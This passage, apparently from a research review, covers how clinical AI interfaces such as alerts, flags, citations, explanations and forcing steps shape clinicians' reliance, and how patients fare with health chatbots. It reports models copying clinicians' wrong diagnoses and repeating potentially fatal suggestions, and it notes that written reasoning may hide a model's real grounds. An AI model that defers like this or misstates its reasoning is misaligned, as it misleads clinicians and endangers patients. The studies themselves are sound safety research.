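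Blocking prevents the clinician from going ahead until they take some action, such as calling a pharmacist. It can be very effective. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system that made doctors phone the laboratory to repeat certain tests, and they phoned after only 3% of the alerts. But blocking can delay or prevent necessary care. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that one nearly unavoidable alert caused clinically important delays to treatment.

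*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* describes an alert in an English hospital that blocked every prescription until the doctor completed a blood-clot assessment or pressed an override button. While entering a long list of drugs, one doctor forgot to press the button for a patient's potassium and found out only when a colleague asked why it was missing. For generated text, blocking is best reserved for severe errors that a fixed rule can identify with near certainty, such as daily methotrexate for arthritis.

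Withholding a whole document is usually wasteful. When Bedi and colleagues had a system reject entire summaries to meet their 15% target, it rejected 28–84% of them, including many with no unsupported sentences. Withholding a single statement wastes less but can create an omission. If the model's confidence about an allergy is low, the summary should flag the allergy for checking rather than leave it out.

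Referring the statement to a specialist makes sense when the first reader couldn't recognise the error. Suppose a chemotherapy dose has a 2% chance of being wrong, and that the error would cause 1,000 units of harm. A general doctor would catch a mistake 30% of the time, and the check would impose a burden of 1 unit, for a net benefit of 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.3 − 1 = 5. A pharmacist would catch it 90% of the time with a burden of 5 units, for a net benefit of 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.9 − 5 = 13. The pharmacist is the better choice unless the delay could harm the patient.

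### What readers conclude from unflagged text

The absence of a flag is some evidence that a statement is correct, and readers may treat it that way. In the opening example, 3 of the 939 unflagged statements are wrong, or about 0.3%, compared with 1.5% of all statements. But this average doesn't show which kinds of error the detector tends to miss, such as false claims that a model repeats every time. *SpanUQ* (2026) therefore advises against displays that imply someone has verified the unflagged text.

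Pennycook, Bear and colleagues measured this kind of false reassurance with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In the first experiment, with 5,271 people, warnings on half of the false headlines made the unmarked headlines seem more accurate, an effect about a third as large as the drop in belief the warnings caused. In the second, 1,568 people said which headlines they would share. They would share 29.8% of the false headlines when no headline was labeled, but 36.2% of the unlabeled false ones when others were stamped "FALSE".

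The participants were laypeople judging political news, so the size of the effect may not apply to clinicians. The mammography readers missed more cancers when the AI hadn't marked them, which suggests that something similar happens in medicine. But Bedi and colleagues' three reviewers didn't show the effect, since they corrected unflagged errors at least as often as flagged ones.

False reassurance can cancel out the benefit of a detector. Suppose that a reader without flags misses 40% of the 15 errors, leaving 6. With flags, the reader corrects 90% of the flagged errors but stops checking everything else. If the detector catches 80% of the errors, 1.2 flagged and 3 unflagged errors remain, or 4.2 in total. If it catches only half, 0.75 flagged and 7.5 unflagged errors remain, more than the 6 left without flags. This reader benefits only if the detector catches more than two-thirds of the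 errors.

Omissions make an unmarked summary even less reassuring. To meet their target for omissions, Bedi and colleagues had to mark 62–72% of the sentences in the longer source documents. Even then, 56–94% of those documents had at least one unmarked omission.

In the second headline experiment, stamping "TRUE" on headlines that fact-checkers had verified eliminated the false reassurance, because readers could see that an unmarked headline was unchecked. A clinical display could similarly label both the doubtful statements and those that passed a check, with a link to the evidence for the latter. If a hospital checks only doses and allergies, the display should make that clear, or readers may assume the rest of the summary was checked too.

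## How warnings, confidence scores and citations change clinicians' decisions

An interface can present the same model output with a confidence score, a source or an explanation, or it can ask for the clinician's own opinion first. Researchers have tested these designs mostly on written cases with known answers. Several designs improved accuracy on average, but some of them may also make doctors more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

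### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

Average accuracy doesn't show how a design changes reliance, so Chanda and colleagues used two measures, each ideally 100%, in their study of CORA, the retrieval system for skin disease. *Adoption* is how often physicians who were wrong at first switched to the model's answer when it was right. *Resistance* is how often physicians who were right at first kept their answer when the model was wrong.

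The balance between them depends on how often the model is right. Take only the disagreements in which either the physician or the model is right, and let q be the share in which it is the model. Then

share of these cases that end correctly = q × adoption + (1 − q) × resistance

Suppose a new display raises adoption from 50% to 70% and lowers resistance from 90% to 60%. If q is 0.8, the share of correct outcomes rises from 58% to 68%, even though physicians abandon right answers four times as often. If q is 0.5, the share falls from 70% to 65%, so whether the display helps can depend on the model.

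### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues posted *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial of planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice that ChatGPT-5.1 had produced in advance. In three of the cases, the advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw two cues.

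According to the trial's registration, the top of the panel shows ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets. Below that, a coloured light rates the particular piece of advice. To set the colour, the software averages confidence ratings for the advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

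Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points. But the overall score doesn't separate accepting correct advice from rejecting wrong advice. Cues that made physicians doubt all the advice could also raise scores when half of it is wrong.

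The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The accuracy figure might have made them more careful in general, or the light might have shown them which cases to examine. A hospital would need to know which, because the figure takes almost no effort to display, while the light requires three more models to assess every answer.

It is also unclear whether the gain would hold up in ordinary use. When errors are rare, most red lights could be false alarms, and clinicians may become less vigilant, as the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and other models may detect these more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, some of which those models would make too.

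An accuracy figure may also be less informative to doctors than it seems. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians evaluate analyses of nine cases written by models and by other physicians. The physicians perceived models with higher benchmark scores as more capable, but the differences they perceived shrank as scores rose. A gap in benchmark scores between two strong models might therefore reflect a difference that physicians can't see, or it might reflect exam skills that matter little in their work.

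General warnings have even less effect, at least on the public. A disclaimer on every answer doesn't help users identify the wrong ones. In *But it sounded confident*, lay users rated a chatbot as confident whether its wording was confident or tentative. Disclaimers made them only modestly more willing to seek a second opinion, and the effect varied greatly between scenarios.

Doctors may work faster when they can see how uncertain a model is. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an imaging model had drawn on MRI scans. When the model's uncertainty was shown, the average review took 38.6 seconds instead of 45.2, and trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. The physicians may have gone straight to the doubtful areas or checked the rest less carefully, and the speed and trust results alone don't show which.

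### Citations

The CORA study shows that citations can accompany both better and worse decisions. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own.

The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. In another 44 instances, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and the physician never reached the right one. The counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians' average would have been higher if they had accepted all its answers.

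Adoption and resistance were both about 64% overall, but they differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| | Citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

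The 34.8% resistance rate comes from only 23 decisions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 17.2% to 52.6%. That interval is still well below the one for answers without apparent support, which starts at 79.2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't randomize how supportive the citations looked. A more plausible wrong answer may be both more likely to come with a relevant citation and more persuasive on its own merits. Physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have read the passages more generously. To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly pair right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and missing citations, as Chanda and colleagues suggest.

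Even if the apparent support caused the whole difference, citations that look supportive would still help on average with this model. Adoption was 42.9 points higher with apparent support and resistance was 57.2 points lower, so the gains exceed the losses when q is above 57%, and q was 78% in the study. But the remaining errors would be harder to catch, because a doctor who checks the citation and thinks it supports the answer has little reason to look further.

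The effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary use. Physicians in the study had to judge every cited passage, a step that a busy doctor may skip. They also couldn't see the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and a famous name might add to a citation's influence. Everyone saw citations, so we can't tell how much of the gain in accuracy came from them. Some of it may have come from thinking about the question twice.

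Chanda and colleagues propose that systems warn the reader when a search finds only weak evidence. They also suggest showing whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same topic, and requiring an explicit check before a physician changes an answer.

### Provenance and a finding that seemed invented

A reader may also reject something true if the interface doesn't show its sources. Sun and Sun (2026) describe such a case in *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To*. One of them, a general practitioner in Shenzhen with more than thirty years' experience, kept notes for three months on an assistant built into the hospital's office software.

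In this case, an inpatient's diagnosis was uncertain. The assistant first favoured antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder, over acute transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. The doctor's colleagues and outside specialists supported a diagnosis of myelitis, and the patient received steroids.

After the doctor uploaded more of the record, the assistant gave a confident justification that included the phrase "T2 hyperintensity at T12-L1", meaning a bright area near the lower end of the spinal cord on an MRI scan. The doctor didn't remember this from the radiology reports and thought it was a hallucination. A search of the record found similar wording in a neurologist's consultation note.

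The doctor had to recheck reports and search through notes because the assistant hadn't shown where the phrase came from. With a label such as "neurology consultation note", a date and a link, the doctor could have found the source in seconds. Without a label, a reader might instead trust the phrase too much, mistaking a colleague's interpretation for part of a formal radiology report, or the model's own inference for a recorded fact.

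Sun and Sun make five proposals:

- Link each important claim to the source text, and show the type of document, the author's role and the date.
- Mark which statements come from the record and which the model inferred.
- Rebuild the summary of the case as new results arrive, so that the clinician doesn't depend on an old conversation.
- Let the clinician register disagreement, and respond with the evidence against the model's claim.
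- Give different kinds of evidence different weight, and show where they conflict.

In another of their cases, a doctor asked about medicines for a teenager with G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition in which some drugs can destroy red blood cells. The assistant described the same drug as both "not recommended" and "generally safe", with references of uneven quality. The doctor noticed the contradiction and consulted trusted drug references. Displaying the two statements side by side would have made the conflict easier to notice.

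This account covers one assistant and one experienced doctor, who helped write it. It shows that hidden sources can make a true statement look invented, but not how often this happens. Sun and Sun didn't test their proposals either. The CORA results are a reason to test those proposals before relying on them, since a source link may reassure readers who don't open it.

### Highlighted passages and descriptive flags

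Highlighting could reduce the work of checking a citation by taking the reader straight to the relevant sentence. In the CORA study, a model chose which sentences to highlight in the cited passages. It was not given CORA's answer, so that the highlighting wouldn't favour that answer. Every physician saw the highlights, so the effect of highlighting is unknown.

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested three aids for people working with AI-written text. Participants worked on eight tasks, half of which contained planted hallucinations. Depending on their group, they got highlights, a prompt to read the source document first, or a prompt to come up with their own response first. Each aid appeared in half of the tasks. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work on these aids as evidence that such measures may make automation bias worse.

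The wording of a flag may also matter. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and laypeople decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental-health emergencies. Their unaided decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the algorithm's output appeared as a descriptive flag instead.

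A flag on a model's treatment advice could similarly read "kidney function not recorded" and leave the decision about the drug to the doctor. With this kind of flag, doctors might still resist bad advice, but they could also follow good advice less often, since the flag doesn't include a recommendation.

### Explanations

An explanation could help a doctor spot faulty reasoning, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested three formats of GPT-4 output on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases with images. One group had no help from a model. The others saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

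The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without a model. The ranked list added 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's, or its first choice on the ranked list. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
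|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

A list of five diagnoses resembles how doctors normally reason, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it makes the options look complete, so the reader stops considering others. The size of the difference between formats is uncertain because each format had only a few wrong diagnoses, and these weren't the same in every format.

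According to the paper, step-by-step reasoning succeeded because it helped doctors judge the model's output. The table only partly supports this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when the model gave its reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which suggests that many judged the conclusion more than the steps.

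Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. Adjusting statistically for this difference didn't remove the advantage, but step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect in the subset of cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. The researchers point out that this subset excludes the cases where a model's help made the most difference.

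Other studies are less favourable to explanations. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise two from 2023. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more with a model's diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations didn't prevent this. Bokov and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer, so a doctor can accept every step without having checked the real cause.

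The effort of checking may explain why the results differ. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem. A doctor can quickly check an explanation that points to one laboratory value, but a page of general reasoning about a rare disease may take as long to assess as the case itself.

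### Asking the clinician to decide first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer, such as a delay or a request for their own opinion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 laypeople. The participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time.

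Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. Others had no AI. The share who picked the right ingredient was:

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
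|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people still did much better on those questions without AI. The overall share of correct answers barely changed, which implies that forcing also made people reject some good suggestions. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that people got about 72% of these right when they saw the explanation at once and 67% with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing reduces reliance on correct predictions.

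On these figures, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would be correct 66% of the time without forcing and 63% with it. This extrapolation is rough because people might behave differently with a better AI, but it suggests that as models improve, hospitals should save forcing for decisions where a wrong answer would be especially harmful.

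Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so clinicians may resist them or find ways around them. On average, the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard about problems. *AI Watchdog* describes a later experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for participants who enjoy such thinking less. Evidence from before language models is mixed too. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors, cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues that found forcing strategies ineffective against bias in diagnosis.

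### First and second opinions

Everett and colleagues randomized 70 physicians to consult a language model either before or after forming their own opinion. Those who consulted it first scored slightly higher overall (85% against 82%), but the difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect the patient, they scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

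This result doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to decide first, because being drawn towards the model's answer usually helped in this trial. The model scored 87% to 90% alone, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the trial provides little evidence about whether physicians resist wrong advice. *AI can mislead radiologists*, an AuntMinnieEurope article on how explanations make AI errors in breast imaging more persuasive, recommends that radiologists first read the images unaided and write down their impression.

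A written first answer also records what the doctor would have decided alone. Without that record, a hospital can't tell whether the model corrected a mistake or caused one. Everett and colleagues could therefore count the cases in which the model made decisions worse only among doctors who had answered before seeing the model's answer.

A model that is shown the doctor's answer first may copy it, as GPT-4 sometimes did in Everett and colleagues' trial. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. The models gave at least three of the same diagnoses as the clinician in 65.8% of runs when they were not shown the clinician's diagnoses, and in 93.5% when they were, although the prompt told them to do their own analysis.

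When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, all the models became more likely to include it, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain came from copying the list. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, 14 of the 21 versions became significantly less likely to find it. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. The misleading input also contained harmful next steps, and GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal.

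Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies. In the three models they tried, telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input. They also ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this filter, the models repeated an average of 5.3% of potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%. The extra runs require more computing power but don't take up the doctor's time.

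The simplest remedy is still to hide the doctor's answer from the model until the model has finished its own. The software can then show where the two answers disagree.

### Comparing effects and time costs

| Study | Design and comparison | Effect when advice is right | Effect when advice is wrong | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | Accuracy figure and traffic light, against advice alone | Not separated | Not separated | Not reported |
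| Chanda and colleagues | Citation that seems supportive, against one that doesn't | Much more adoption | Much less resistance | Not compared |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning, against a bare diagnosis | Slightly more agreement | Little difference | About 126 more words to read |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Ranked list, against a bare diagnosis | Slightly less agreement | Much more agreement | About 146 more words to read |
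| Buçinca and colleagues | Forcing, against an explanation at once | Slightly fewer correct answers | More correct answers | 30 seconds in one design |
| Everett and colleagues | Model second, against model first | Worse diagnosis and next steps overall | Not tested separately | 57 seconds more per case |

The designs that are quickest to use aren't clearly the safest. A citation takes only a moment to glance at, but that glance may persuade a clinician to abandon a right answer. Cognitive forcing protects better against wrong advice but takes time on every case, including the many in which the model is right. Step-by-step reasoning adds about half a minute of reading at 240 words a minute. Over 20 patients, that is about ten minutes, the same as a 30-second delay for each.

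The extra 57 seconds in the trial by Everett and colleagues could be due to chance. When they excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. Physicians in both groups spent more than ten minutes on each case, which few could do for every patient. A hospital might therefore ask for an independent first answer only before decisions where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, such as starting chemotherapy.

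None of the experiments in the table involved visit notes or record summaries. Checking a statement in a summary against the sentence it came from is usually much quicker than working out a diagnosis. If the benefit depends on how much effort checking takes, direct links to the record should help more in summaries than citations do in diagnostic advice, though the links wouldn't reveal what a summary left out.

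## Patients who use chatbots without a clinician

A patient at home has no medical training and usually no record to check a chatbot's answer against. The patient also has to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do with the answer. A patient can therefore end up with the wrong plan even when the model is accurate, and testing the model alone won't reveal the problem.

### Members of the public with and without a chatbot

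In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe a randomized study they ran from the University of Oxford between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

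The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read one or two scenarios as though the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses.

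When the models received the scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

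### Where the conversations failed

The study's figures show how much was lost at each stage:

| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| The model talks to a participant | About 69%, averaged over the three models |
| The participant gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The first drop occurred largely because participants left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be.

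The second drop means that in at least a third of cases, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the participant's answer contained none. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. One participant said they trusted a chatbot partly because it "seemed pretty confident".

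The models made mistakes of their own. In one conversation, a chatbot told a user in Britain to call both an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number. In two others, users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the user sent to emergency care had described "the worst headache I've ever had". A doctor would have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it began.

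Exam questions and simulated patients would not have revealed most of this. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' scores also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. The simulations by Zuo and colleagues probably have the same weakness. In them, conversation changed accuracy by at most six percentage points unless the patient favoured a wrong diagnosis.

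The participants weren't ill, which could bias the results in either direction. A sick person can answer a question about their own body that the scenario didn't cover, but may also be frightened or in pain. The models date from 2024, and OpenAI told Riddle that it has since addressed some of the concerns. A newer model may ask better questions, but it still has to explain its answer to someone who can't judge whether the answer is right.

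### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases between 9 and 11 January. *Triage* means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. The researchers varied details such as the patient's race and sex to make 16 versions of each case, 960 in all.

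Half of the cases had a single correct answer. Among these, ChatGPT Health did well on moderately urgent problems and badly on the most and least urgent ones. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home (64.8%), although it never sent any of them to an emergency department.

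When the case gave only symptoms and history, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care for 95.3% of the patients who could have stayed at home, compared with 34.4% when the case also included findings such as test results. Most people asking about a sore throat don't have a negative strep test to report, so the higher figure is closer to ordinary use.

The figure for missed emergencies is based on 64 responses to only four cases, covering two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. For ketoacidosis, the chatbot missed the emergency in 5 of 32 responses, or about 16%. In a separate test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it missed none in 128 responses. It apparently identified textbook emergencies but did worse when the danger lay in how the illness was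 likely to develop. In one asthma case, it noted an early sign of failing breathing but concluded that the patient could wait.

The chatbot's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, was also unreliable. It appeared for only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 versions of the case without test results and in none of the 16 that added normal results irrelevant to the suicide risk. A user who doesn't get the banner cannot know that it should have appeared.

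#### OpenAI's reply and a later replication

OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect how people use the product. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which the patient answers follow-up questions. The test allowed the chatbot only one reply to one message and told it to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

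Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this mattered. They gave the original cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency cases, the share of answers that counted as insufficiently urgent was:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies missed |
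|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, under the original rules | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| A patient's own words | Free text | 50.0% |
| A patient's own words | One of four letters | 20.8% |

In free text, the models often gave conditional plans. For ketoacidosis without test results, they typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. This counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" because only the main recommendation was scored. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers included such conditions and 37% included a question for the patient.

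The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and didn't agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay care in that case. Three physicians set the original standard and only one reviewed it, so the disagreement casts doubt on the exact figure of 52% but doesn't show that the advice was safe.

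OpenAI's objection is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the product is safe. A plan with conditions protects only a patient who reads to the end, has a glucose meter and acts on the reading. Bean and colleagues did allow a full conversation, and people using the models did much worse than the models alone. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which researchers script the patient's replies in advance, so that the model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice. That test still wouldn't measure what the patient decides to do.

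Other results from 2026 are more encouraging about emergencies. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), six models chose the right level of care in 89% of responses. They generally recognised emergencies but more often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with cases that could be watched at home. Half of the cases were emergencies, a far larger share than in everyday chatbot use, so the overall accuracy depends heavily on the cases the models found easier.

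### Spotting errors without medical training

In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues compared how well experts, laypeople and models recognise wrong answers to health questions. They had GPT-3.5 answer 2,077 questions, with deliberate errors in about three-quarters of the answers. One answer blamed pneumonia on cold air and dairy products. Thirty people with medical degrees and 30 without judged a sample of 500 answers.

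The main measure was *macro-F1*, which averages the F1 scores for finding wrong answers and for finding right ones. Experts scored 0.70, laypeople 0.57 and GPT-4 0.56. If the sample had the same mix of right and wrong answers as the full set, tossing a coin would score about 0.47. Laypeople therefore did not do much better than chance, even though they were told to look for errors.

The experts' results are harder to interpret. The experts judged between 59% and 81% of answers correctly, depending on where the questions came from, but the paper also reports almost perfect agreement between the experts and the intended labels. These findings are unlikely to both be true of the same judgements. The gap between experts and laypeople is more believable than the exact scores because it appeared on all three sets of questions.

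The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small LLaMA-2 model, all now several generations old. A current model would probably find more of these errors, but errors written on request may be cruder than those it makes by accident. Some of the experts' advantage came from looking things up on websites such as the NHS's. Patients can do this too, but they have to suspect an answer before they check it.

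Patients can't judge a medical chatbot's accuracy by its popularity. In January 2026, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (*Do No Harm?*) found 6,233 medical chatbots that people had built on ChatGPT and published in OpenAI's store. They tested 1,500 with automated measures of accuracy. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy had no meaningful correlation with the number of conversations or reviews. About nine in ten of all the chatbots had no user ratings.

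### Hedged wording

A chatbot could show patients which parts of an answer to doubt by wording those parts more cautiously. People respond to such wording when they have little other information. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, so each may come from as few as 25 responses, and the tests didn't involve medical advice.

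Lay users' ratings in *But it sounded confident* suggest that a tentative phrase may have much less effect inside a long medical answer. The rest of the answer could explain this, since survey respondents in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) said that the objective tone and clear presentation of AI answers increased their trust.

Hedging helps only if a model hedges wrong answers more often than right ones, just as a confidence score helps only if it tends to be lower for wrong answers. If a model hedges a correct instruction to go to hospital, the patient may stay at home.

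### Disappearing disclaimers

Chatbots have become less likely to remind people that they aren't doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with this disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one. The 2022 figure comes from only one model, but the rate also fell in each year after that.

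Even at the start, disclaimers were rare where patients most needed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer in its answers to a case and how often those answers were potentially harmful.

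Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and that advice is still very common. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025 (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Unlike a fixed disclaimer, the advice became more pressing as the questions became more urgent.

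The researchers had judged that online advice would be enough at first for about a third of these patients. Telling nearly everyone to see a doctor doesn't help people decide whether they need one. The useful part of the answer is how soon to go and what would make it urgent.

How often models give disclaimers depends heavily on the task and on what counts as a disclaimer. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) found health disclaimers in 82.8% of written answers about low back pain, but in only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every written answer and in no answers about images. A patient who uploads a scan could easily take the missing disclaimer as a sign that the reading is more reliable.

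### Warnings a patient can act on

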